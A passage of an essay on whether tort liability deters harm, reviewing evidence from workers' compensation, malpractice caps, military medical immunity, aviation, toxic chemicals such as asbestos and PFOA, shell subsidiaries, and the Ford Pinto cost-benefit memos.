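Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, studied a much later period. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with newly collected federal figures on deaths at work, and related death rates to the compensation available. They estimated that death rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. By this estimate, the incentive from higher premiums outweighed any loss of care by workers.

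By 1982, however, every state had workers' compensation. Viscusi and Moore had to infer what would happen without it by comparing more and less generous benefits, so their estimate extrapolates well beyond what they could observe. The estimate also covers many industries at once and doesn't contradict the finding on early coal mines.

Most modern studies find that more generous benefits raise the number of nonfatal injuries. Fishback and Kantor offer several reasons why these might respond differently from deaths. A death costs the employer far more, so preventing deaths is a better use of its safety budget. Workers can get paid time off for a real or faked back sprain, but they cannot enjoy the compensation for a fatal accident. Generous benefits also encourage workers to report injuries they would once have ignored. And because benefits are tax-free, rising taxes brought them closer to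 take-home pay, so time off work cost workers less than it had cost a miner in 1915.

### Limits on damages against doctors

An American patient who wins a malpractice case can collect damages for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and for non-economic losses, mainly pain and suffering. Many states cap non-economic damages. If a jury awards a patient $200,000 for economic losses and $1 million for pain in a state with a $250,000 cap, the patient gets $450,000.

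Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted caps on malpractice damages. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) uses these reforms to test whether hospitals became less safe when liability fell. An early draft, which the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed in 2015 on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, compared the five states with 26 others that did not impose caps in those years. It measured safety with government-designed indicators that count preventable injuries recorded in hospital bills, such as an instrument left inside a patient.

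Preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with new caps, relative to the others. The rise was gradual, so earlier researchers may have missed it if they looked only at the first year or two. Deaths did not clearly rise. Zabinski and Black concluded that hospitals and doctors were making more mistakes, but usually not fatal ones.

The result is surprising because malpractice law puts so little of the cost of mistakes on the people who make them. According to Engstrom, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid. On those figures, fewer than two in a hundred of these patients are paid, although they probably include many of the worst injured. Insurance usually covers the payment, and insurers rarely raise a doctor's premium because of that doctor's own claims. Malpractice insurance therefore mostly lacks the experience rating that gave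 factory owners a reason to fit guards.

The study has two main weaknesses. Hospital bills record only some preventable injuries, and hospitals may change how they fill them in. Five states is also a small number, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in health care or regulation there could have caused the rise. The results are consistent across states and types of injury, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

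### Military patients who cannot sue

A cap only reduces damages, but the US military provides a comparison with no liability at all. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but their spouses and children can, even at the same hospital. Soldiers can also sue if a civilian hospital treats them.

Frakes and Gruber used these differences in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). They measured how much less care soldiers received on base than off base, and subtracted the same difference for patients who could always sue. The remainder should be the effect of immunity from lawsuits. A simpler comparison could mislead, because soldiers are fitter than their families and military hospitals may practise medicine differently from civilian ones. The study focused on hospital stays, using records from 2003 to 2013 that covered nearly 12 million people.

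They also studied hospital closures. Between 2003 and 2013 the military closed the hospitals at Fort Rucker in Alabama, Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina and more than a dozen other places, and many of the soldiers nearby moved to civilian care, where they could sue. In areas that lost a hospital, the intensity of soldiers' treatment rose by about 3% to 4% relative to that of other patients. Much of this rise came in the first year, as soldiers switched hospitals. This timing makes it harder to argue that the difference arose because sicker soldiers chose civilian hospitals.

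Immunity reduced the care patients received by about 5% overall. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%, according to NBER's research summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber found no sign that patients who could not sue died, returned to hospital or suffered safety incidents more often.

These results show that the threat of lawsuits can change what professionals do, even when insurance or the government pays the damages. The law judges doctors partly on what they should have known, since a doctor can be negligent for failing to order a test that a competent colleague would have ordered. Doctors under that rule investigate more, as the theory predicts. Much of the extra testing may have been wasted, because patients did no better. The theory also allows for such waste when people aren't sure what a court will require.

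However, the lack of harm isn't certain. Only about one in 200 hospital patients in the data died within 90 days, and about one in 65 suffered a safety incident, so a small change in either rate would be hard to detect. Soldiers are young and healthy, so a missed test may matter less to them than to an 80-year-old. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, and a civilian doctor paid for each test might keep ordering them even without the threat of a lawsuit.

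### Why most hospital studies find no effect

The largest review of safety and quality in medicine comes from Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*. They collected 37 studies published since 1990, which measured liability in many ways, including damage caps, insurance premiums, past claims and legal immunity. Most found no link with the quality of care:

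| What the studies measured | Number of studies | No link with liability | Limited evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care during pregnancy and birth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths among other patients | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies measured several things. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

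*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the medical journal *JAMA*, argued that the review might have been biased towards finding no effect because it combined major legal changes with minor ones, and with measures such as premiums that only partly reflect how likely a doctor is to be sued. Doctors also often understand malpractice law poorly and don't respond much to real differences in their liability risk. If a doctor in Texas never noticed the cap, comparing Texas with another state won't show how that doctor would behave without liability.

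A finding of no link can also come from imprecise data. Suppose a researcher estimates that a cap raised injuries by 2%, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way. The researcher would report no significant effect, but the data would also be consistent with the 10% to 15% rise in the Zabinski and Black draft. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) raise this problem in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, the most recent large review, which covers more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms. Researchers have few separate changes in state law to compare, so wide margins of error are common.

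Courtemanche and Garuccio nevertheless agree with Mello and colleagues on the main point. They find good evidence that caps on non-economic damages reduce doctors' risk of claims, attract doctors to a state and cut some kinds of treatment. Patients generally did not fare worse afterwards, which suggests that some of the lost treatment had done little good. However, besides the rise in preventable injuries that Zabinski and Black found, one study found more deaths from medical complications after caps, but two others found fewer accidental deaths.

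The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review with a grant, and hospitals benefit from caps. The review seems to describe individual studies fairly, and it includes those that count against caps. But Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that most of the older studies used a statistical method that can give misleading results when states change their laws in different years and the effects differ between them.

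Another reform gives more support to the idea that liability can improve care. In many states, a patient injured by several defendants could traditionally collect the whole award from any one of them, even a hospital that was only 10% at fault. Many states have limited this rule so that each defendant pays closer to its own share. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted nine findings on birth outcomes after such limits, of which six showed improvements and three showed no effect. One possible explanation is that careless doctors could no longer count as easily on someone else to pay, even though victims could collect less in total. Courtemanche and Garuccio do not test this explanation.

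The standard of care may matter too. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that changed how courts decide what counts as competent treatment. Where courts began to expect more of doctors, the quality of care seemed to improve. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that injuries to mothers and preventable complications fell in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change where care was already good.

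This is roughly what one would expect from a negligence rule, since only doctors below the new standard had to change. A cap leaves the standard where it was and mostly changes how much an insurer pays. Caps may therefore be a poor test of whether negligence law affects doctors, even though researchers have studied them more than any other reform.

### Small aircraft and their pilots

Makers of small planes used to face lawsuits over aircraft that were decades old. American production of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994, and the industry blamed liability. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. It bars most claims against the maker of an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft is 18 years old, unless it was carrying passengers on a scheduled service.

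A maker loses the act's protection if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation safety regulator, or withheld required safety information from it, and the deception or omission is connected to the accident. A maker that never learned of a defect in its old planes therefore keeps the protection.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the act's 18-year limit to compare aircraft still covered by product liability with aircraft that no longer were. They found that the probability of an accident fell once an aircraft passed the limit. Evidence on the behaviour of pilots and owners also suggested that they took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

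Coal miners took more risks when compensation became more likely, and pilots took fewer when it became less likely. In both cases the victims had much control over the danger. A pilot decides whether to fly into bad weather, and an owner decides whether to pay for maintenance.

The finding is much weaker evidence about manufacturers. By the time a plane turns 18, its maker can do little to make it safer beyond issuing warnings and replacement parts. A comparison of planes on either side of the age limit therefore mostly measures changes in pilots' and owners' care. If the act also led makers to design new planes less carefully, the resulting accidents would occur in planes of every age, and the comparison would miss them. That effect is probably small, though, because makers can still be sued over each new plane for 18 years.

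### Whether individuals think about being sued

Most of this evidence concerns employers, hospitals and doctors, who have insurers and lawyers to tell them about liability. Private individuals may hardly think about it. Jonathan Cardi, Randall Penfield and Albert Yoon tested this in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), a survey experiment with more than 700 first-year law students. The students read about risky acts and rated how likely they were to do each one. Each student was randomly assigned one of four versions, which differed only in the legal consequences.

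The threat of criminal punishment made the law students considerably less willing to take the risks, but the threat of being sued had no statistically significant effect. They presumably think about lawsuits more than most people do, so the general public might respond even less to the threat of one.

But people's survey answers may differ from what they would do with their own money at stake. Much of the pressure from liability also reaches people through insurance premiums and employers' rules, and the students faced neither. For example, a delivery company may limit its drivers' hours because of a lawsuit, even if the drivers never think about being sued.

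Evidence from real drivers is mixed. From the 1970s, several places adopted no-fault car insurance, under which people injured in crashes claim from an insurer instead of suing the other driver. Engstrom reports on Jotwell that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which abolished lawsuits over crashes altogether. Others, using data from American states and more advanced statistical methods, found no effect.

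### Where liability seems to prevent accidents

van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, examined reviews of the evidence on several kinds of liability, including malpractice and car accidents. In every field but one, the liability of company directors to shareholders, they found no conclusive evidence that liability deters harm or that it fails to. That is a fair description of the evidence as a whole, but it averages over situations in which liability should work very differently.

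The workplace studies give the strongest support for deterrence. In those workplaces, the employer paid for nearly every injury, could prevent many of them cheaply, and often paid higher premiums if it didn't. In coal mines the employer also paid but couldn't prevent the extra accidents at a reasonable cost. Malpractice law reaches only a small share of negligent injuries, and the doctor seldom pays, so its weak record is poor evidence of what would happen if the people causing harm usually paid for it. The aircraft study shows that victims' care can matter more than defendants' care, but this finding should have little relevance when the victims are bystanders who cannot protect themselves.

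Workers' compensation also weakens the usual objection that liability is an expensive way to help victims. It pays them through insurance, without a lawsuit over fault, and still gives employers a reason to prevent accidents if each firm's premiums depend on its accident record. But it depends on knowing that work caused the injury, which is easy when a machine crushes a hand and much harder when a worker develops cancer 20 years after handling a chemical.

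## Toxic chemicals: untested products and victims who cannot prove the cause

To win damages for a disease blamed on a chemical, a victim must prove that the chemical can cause the disease in people (general causation) and that it caused the victim's own case (specific causation). *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases*, which defends these requirements, reports that American courts broadly agree on them. Medical and work records may help prove specific causation, but proving general causation takes scientific studies, which nobody has done for most chemicals.

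The law professor Wendy Wagner, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), argued that the law is partly to blame for the lack of testing. If a company never studies a chemical's long-term effects, victims lack the evidence they need, and doing the research may give them evidence to use against the company. Hers is the best-known argument that liability rewards ignorance, and Ramakrishnan has since made a similar one about AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

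### Why a chemical maker may prefer not to test

Wagner accepts that science cannot answer every question about a chemical. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. But much of the ignorance is avoidable. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, listed 33 laboratory tests for chemicals, one or two of which would be enough for a first screening.

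The maker is in the best position to run such tests, and can do so before selling the product. Victims may have no reason to investigate until they fall ill decades later, and then they have a limited time to sue. Government laboratories cannot do all the testing themselves. By 1987 they had tested only 308 substances for cancer in animals, and each study took about six to eight years.

A company that does test gets little protection in return. Some American states let a maker avoid liability if its research was as good as the science of the time allowed, much like the development-risk defence in Europe. Other states reject this defence, and even where it is allowed, a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short. In either case, the company faces a lawsuit in which its own studies are the main evidence.

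Suppose a company has sold a solvent for 20 years, and there is a 10% chance that it causes cancer. If it does, workers already exposed will suffer $200 million of harm, and continued sales will cause another $100 million unless the company spends $20 million on a new recipe. A $3 million study would show whether the solvent causes cancer. Nobody can undo the past exposure, but the company should still run the study for society's sake, because the study and any new recipe would cost $5 million on average and prevent an average of $10 million of future harm.

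Even under strict liability, the company may not want to study the solvent. If the study shows that the solvent causes cancer, the company will owe $200 million to past victims and have to pay for the new recipe, so the study costs it $25 million on average. If the company does nothing and nobody else studies the solvent, it pays nothing. If outsiders were certain to discover a real danger eventually, doing nothing would cost it $30 million on average. The company will therefore run the study only if it thinks outsiders have a better than 83% chance of finding a real danger. Before the first sale, when there are no past victims to pay, a 50% chance would be enough.

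Shavell found that strict liability leads firms to investigate, but Wagner objects that this assumes victims can get evidence from a source other than the firm. The earlier testing example also treated the share of victims who could prove the cause as fixed. With an untested chemical, that share is low because the company decided not to test.

Making companies pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the disease would require the same evidence. Wagner suspects it could make matters worse, since only companies with no studies would be sure to pay nothing.

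Wagner's argument concerns common diseases that appear late, such as most cancers, and does not apply to every toxic product. If a cleaning fluid burns people's hands within minutes, they can identify the cause without laboratory tests. Causation is also easier to prove for a signature disease, one so rare without exposure to a particular substance that the diagnosis points to the cause.

### How much testing companies did

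The National Research Council's 1984 survey, on which Wagner relies, estimated how much anyone knew about the dangers of different types of chemical:

| Type of chemical | No toxicity information | Enough for at least a partial health assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and other ingredients of medicines | 25% | 36% |
| Pesticides and their other ingredients | 38% | 34% |
| Food additives | 46% | 19% |
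| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% | 16% |
| Other chemicals in commerce | 76% to 82% | 10% to 12% |

The law did not require testing for most of the roughly 48,500 chemicals in the last row. But makers of drugs and pesticides generally had to test their products before selling them, so the table suggests that a legal duty to test makes a large difference.

The survey is weaker evidence that liability discourages testing. Even a company that nobody could sue would have a financial reason not to test, because testing costs money, customers tend to assume that products are safe, and competitors can use the results for free. Wagner acknowledged that apparently nobody had measured how liability rules affect testing for delayed harm. But the survey also found that companies had tested chemicals produced in large amounts no more often than others. If fear of lawsuits had driven testing, we would expect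 companies to have tested those chemicals more, since they reach more people. So liability was at least not doing much to encourage testing.

### What the asbestos companies knew

Lawsuits over asbestos eventually uncovered letters and minutes that show what companies did in practice. Asbestos is a fireproof mineral fibre that American companies used in pipe insulation, brake linings and ships. Its dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is rare in people who never breathed asbestos.

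The danger of asbestosis was public by 1930, when Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported to the British government that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Britain introduced dust regulations the following year.

In the autumn of 1935 the editor of an American trade magazine, *Asbestos*, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, whether it could at last publish something about asbestosis. Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible.

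The next year the two companies and several others agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory in New York State for experiments on animals, on condition that they controlled publication. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told them that an unusually large share of one group of mice had developed lung tumours after breathing asbestos. The experiment was small and designed to study scarring, so it didn't settle whether asbestos caused cancer. The sponsors made sure that the results the laboratory published in 1951, after Gardner's death, left out the tumours. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor in Quebec, had advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early asbestosis, as long as they could still work.

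In all of this, the companies were concealing bad news from the people in danger. Their record also includes a clear case of wilful ignorance. In March 1957 the Asbestos Textile Institute, a trade association, decided not to pay for a study of lung cancer among asbestos workers. According to the minutes, some members felt that it would "stir up a hornet's nest and put the whole industry under suspicion". The companies already had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused lung cancer. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll had found about ten times the usual rate of the disease among men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of an asbestos factory.

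Most of the evidence on asbestos insulation installers came from outside the industry. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, and two colleagues used union records to trace 632 insulation workers. They counted 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about seven expected at ordinary death rates.

Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, sued several insulation makers in Texas but died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour. It noted that none of the makers had ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them. Failing to test did not protect them, because the court applied constructive knowledge, holding that a manufacturer must test its products and must know what an expert in its field would know.

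The rule worked in Borel's case because other people had done the research and because asbestosis is a signature disease, caused only by asbestos. A victim of an unstudied solvent could prove that the maker should have tested it and still lose, because the victim could not show what the tests would have found.

Simpson's letters came out in lawsuits in 1977, and lawyers used the letters to argue for punitive damages. In 1982 Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy with about 16,500 lawsuits against it. The sociologists Calhoun and Hiller argue that the bankruptcy was not the travesty of justice that critics alleged. They point out that a powerful company can postpone liability for years but may also have the resources to compensate victims of diseases that develop slowly. But the trust that took over the claims ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid most victims a tenth or less of what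 it calculates their claims are worth.

The asbestos record therefore supports Wagner's argument only in part. The companies suppressed knowledge more than they avoided it, and a rule that punishes concealment would have covered much of what they did. But liability came too late to influence the people who made the decisions. Almost 40 years passed between Simpson's letter and the *Borel* judgment. Wagner cites research suggesting that managers expect to change jobs, and perhaps companies, before the long-term costs of their decisions appear.

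### Making companies pay for not knowing

Margaret Berger, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, proposed in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997) that victims in toxic chemical cases should no longer have to prove general causation. Instead, a company would be liable if it failed to develop and share the information people needed to judge the risks of its product. In the solvent example, avoiding the $3 million study would no longer protect the company from liability, because workers with cancer could sue it for failing to do the study.

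The obvious objection is that the company would also pay people whom its product never harmed. *Learning the Wrong Lessons from "An American Tragedy"* (Bernstein, 2006) illustrates this with Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness. Bernstein was arguing against a narrower proposal that Berger made with Aaron Twerski in 2005. Under that proposal, patients could have claimed damages if the maker of a drug that only relieved discomfort had failed to warn them of a possible risk that it knew about or should have tested for. The damages would have been for losing the chance to refuse the drug.

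About 30 million women took Bendectin, a drug for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, and some 10,000 of their babies would have had limb defects by chance alone. If each family received $1 million (an invented figure), the maker would owe $10 billion for a harmless drug. When the first lawsuit began in 1977, 14 studies had already found no link between Bendectin and birth defects. Thousands of families sued anyway, and the maker withdrew the drug. Birth defects did not become rarer afterwards, but pregnant women lost the only approved treatment for a condition that puts about one in a hundred of them in hospital.

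Bendectin counts less clearly against Berger's original idea, which was to punish companies for a lack of research, because few drugs of its kind had been studied more. However, Bernstein concedes that the 14 studies were too weak to rule out a small increase in birth defects. A jury would have had to decide, with a sick child in the courtroom, whether the maker should have paid for stronger ones. A fixed list of basic tests, like the National Research Council's, would make that decision easier. Companies could then avoid liability by running the tests, and only those that skipped them would risk paying for diseases they hadn't caused.

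Schachtman Law's *Cancel Causation*, a blog post that strongly opposes Berger's approach, warns that judges and juries may let their opinion of a product replace evidence about it. For example, according to the post, some judges were at first too ready to accept weak evidence against silicone breast implants because they considered the implants frivolous, and became more critical of the evidence when they realised that about a third of the operations followed breast cancer surgery.

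Another option is to make the company pay for research first and for injuries only if the research finds a link. The law professor Alexandra Lahav calls this the knowledge remedy. Wagner (2022) builds on it in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that the law should make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know, as well as disclose what they know.

Something close to this happened in West Virginia, where DuPont had used PFOA, one of the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, to make Teflon. The PFOA had got into local drinking water. In a settlement that a court approved in 2005, DuPont agreed to fund a panel of three independent epidemiologists. They used data on about 69,000 people and by 2012 had found a probable link between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Under the settlement, DuPont could not dispute that PFOA can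 cause those six diseases, and residents gave up their claims for diseases the panel had not linked to PFOA. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours settled about 3,550 lawsuits for $671 million.

This largely avoids the problem of Bendectin, because DuPont would have paid only for the research if its product had been harmless. But the studies took seven years, and DuPont agreed to them only after residents sued.

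### Duties to report and test

Governments can also order companies to test. The main American law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly if they learn that a chemical may present a substantial risk. Like any compulsory disclosure rule, this can discourage testing, because the duty covers only what a company learns. Wagner points out that a company reporting bad results could expect regulators to demand more tests or limit sales, while a company with nothing to report would probably be left alone. Only about 17% of companies' notices on new chemicals included any safety information on long-term effects.

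The act also let the EPA require tests, but the agency first had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people would be substantially exposed to it. The EPA therefore needed some information about a chemical before it could demand more. By 1989, after more than a decade under the act, it had received complete test data on only six chemicals.

Companies also sometimes failed to report evidence of risks. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap fines for companies that submitted overdue reports, and it received more than 10,000. DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby, and the EPA accused it of failing to report this and other findings. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million, about a fortieth of what it and Chemours later paid the residents.

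Publicity sometimes got companies to provide safety data faster than the law did. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. The following year the EPA and the chemical industry launched a voluntary programme in which companies agreed to supply basic data on more than 2,000 widely used chemicals. The companies could evidently afford to produce or collect this information, but they agreed to do so only after not having it became embarrassing.

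Congress strengthened the act in 2016. The EPA can now order some tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must rule on the safety of each new chemical before a company can start making it. Reviewing the chemicals already on the market is slower. The EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the only type American companies still imported, until 2024.

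### Polluted land and buyers who must investigate

The Superfund law of 1980 deals with ignorance more directly. It imposes strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste, and the current owner of a site can be liable even if someone else polluted it. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied how companies respond to this law. As background, they put the average cost of cleaning up a site on the EPA's priority list at $43 million.

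In 1986 Congress protected innocent buyers of polluted land, but only if they had made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase and had no reason to know of the pollution. Buyers of commercial land therefore routinely hire a consultant to search old records, visit the site and interview people who know its history.

At first, however, a buyer who investigated and found pollution lost the protection too. Such buyers had good reason to walk away, which could leave old industrial land empty. In 2002 Congress extended the protection to people who investigate, find pollution and buy anyway, if they take reasonable steps to control it. Anyone who wants the protection must now investigate before buying.

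The inquiry the rule requires doesn't usually include soil samples unless something looks suspicious, so a buyer can do everything required and still miss buried waste. The rule also applies only at the time of purchase, so someone who already owns a site gains no protection by investigating it. An innocent owner who discovers pollution becomes liable if they then sell without telling the buyer, a risk an owner can avoid by never taking a sample.

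### Moving the danger into a smaller company

All these rules have less effect on a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay damages. A large company can exploit this by giving its most dangerous work to a separate company with few assets, because the law generally does not make shareholders, including parent companies, pay a company's debts.

This also removes the reason to investigate. If a subsidiary with $10 million of assets sold the solvent, it could lose at most $10 million. Even if outsiders were certain to uncover any danger, its average loss would be only $1 million, less than the $3 million study would cost.

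Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs that companies had split up in this way by examining how many small firms entered different American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for workers' diseases rose sharply. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports their finding that far more small firms entered the industries where workers were more often exposed to substances known or suspected to cause cancer. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies had been shedding their most hazardous work.

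They did not observe companies splitting up, and there are other explanations. Small firms may have competed better because they could go bankrupt instead of paying, even if no large company split up. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that small firms could enter even if every firm paid in full. If harm grows faster than output, higher liability makes large-scale production less economical, so existing firms shrink and leave room for new ones. Under this explanation, the new firms are as careful as they should be. However, van 't Veld and colleagues cite a later study of the same data that found more direct evidence of companies splitting up.

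They also describe what happened when the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in American waters. Some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship, and a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage for at least ten cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the act, so it can't explain the whole increase.

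Akey and Appel have stronger evidence because they could compare similar factories before and after a change in the law. Until 1998, some federal appeals courts made parent companies pay for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary if they controlled it or could have controlled it. Other courts required more before making a parent pay. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as a site's operator only if it had itself helped to run the polluting facility. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere.

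Over the next five years, factories in the affected areas released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison group, which included factories with the same parent company. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15% to 17%. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity. The increase was concentrated among financially weaker subsidiaries, as one would expect if parent companies were counting on not having to pay.

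The study measures pounds of waste, not illness, so it doesn't show how much harm the ruling caused. It also captures only the effect of a change in the parents' protection, since they were already safe from many of their subsidiaries' debts. A newer study suggests that corporate structure may matter more than this. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, each additional layer of companies between parent and subsidiary was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions. But this is only a correlation, and companies may add layers around work that was already polluting.

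## Car makers: safety memos used as evidence in court

A chemical maker that never studies a solvent may leave its victims with no evidence. Car makers can't stay that ignorant, because designing a car means crashing prototypes, pricing parts and meeting federal safety standards. Their files record what engineers knew about a danger and what it would have cost to reduce it. An injured person's lawyers can demand those files and show them to a jury, which may then award punitive damages.

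W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, argues that such awards led American car makers to stop weighing risks against costs. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), he traces the problem to the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s.

### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles an hour. The impact punctured the fuel tank, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered disfiguring burns over his whole body. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive damages excessive and cut them to $3.5 million.

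Ford appealed and lost. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the appeals judge Stephen Tamura (1981) described what the company had known. Ford had crash-tested prototypes and finished Pintos at about 21 miles an hour, and their tanks had leaked or torn open. Individual fixes would have cost between $1.80 and about $10 a car. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's at up to 34 to 38 miles an hour. In April 1971 Ford's managers discussed a report recommending that the company save $20.9 million across all its models by waiting until 1976 to fit a shield or liner, at $4 to $8 a car.

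California allowed punitive damages only if the defendant knew that its conduct would probably injure people and deliberately did nothing about it. Much of the proof that Ford met this standard came from its own crash tests. Without them, Grimshaw could still have won compensation under strict liability, but the case for punitive damages would have been much weaker.

But Ford also ran the tests to find out whether the Pinto would meet a proposed government rule that cars must survive a 20-mile-an-hour crash without leaking much fuel. The case relied on testimony as well as documents. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme, testified that top managers knew about the problem with the tank and went ahead to save money.

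Tamura argued that without punitive damages, a manufacturer might treat compensation as a cost of doing business and leave the defect unfixed. The largest federal fine for a related series of safety violations was then $800,000. Even the $3.5 million in punitive damages was about 0.4% of Ford's 1976 profit.

### The memo about burn deaths

The best-known document in the Pinto story is a 1973 analysis by two Ford employees. They estimated that changes to fuel systems would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks. The changes would, by their estimate, prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns, at $67,000 each, and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, at $700 each. These benefits came to only $49.6 million, so the changes did not seem worth making.

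The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) that Ford did not use this memo to decide to leave Pinto drivers at risk of burning, although many people have since believed it did. The memo was about fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a new rule, and it covered vehicles from every manufacturer. The Pinto had already been on sale for more than two years, so the memo can't have influenced its original design. Viscusi writes that lawyers nevertheless used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But Tamura relied on the 1971 report about savings to explain why Ford delayed the fixes.

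Schwartz also corrected the death toll. The magazine *Mother Jones* had estimated in 1977 that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, whereas the regulator counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions. The Pinto's overall death rate was ordinary for a small car of its time, but it did worse than average in fatal rear-end fires, the danger at issue in Grimshaw's case. Ford had also found the weakness in its own tests and put off cheap repairs. A Ford manager therefore went too far in later telling the trade publication WardsAuto that Schwartz had exposed the exploding Pinto as a myth.

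The memo's arithmetic had a serious flaw in the value it put on a life, $200,000. This figure came from the regulator's own 1972 estimate of what a road death cost society, most of which was lost production, though Viscusi says Ford took it from court awards. Either way, it measured what survivors lose when someone dies, not what people would pay to avoid dying.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to measure how much money people accept in exchange for a small risk of death. If workers accept an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2013, and it is worth about $1.8 million in 1973 prices. With Ford's other numbers unchanged, the $11 fix passes the cost-benefit test at any value above about $690,000, so a better analysis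 would have supported it.

### Later verdicts

General Motors (GM) had a similar memo. In 1973 the engineer Edward Ivey also valued each life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing every fatal fuel fire would be worth only about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw the memo in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Viscusi values each life at $7 million and puts the benefit of moving the tank at $77 per car, so here too a sound analysis would have supported the victims' case.

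Viscusi lists eleven punitive awards of $100 million or more against car and tyre makers for personal injuries, and finds that a company's own risk analysis figured prominently in five. Such documents can therefore be dangerous to a defendant, but the list doesn't show that they caused the awards, because it leaves out cases in which an analysis helped the company or made no difference. Companies rarely pay such sums in full. The trial judge cut the Malibu award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out a $250 million award against Chrysler over a door latch.

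### Testing whether jurors punish the analysis itself

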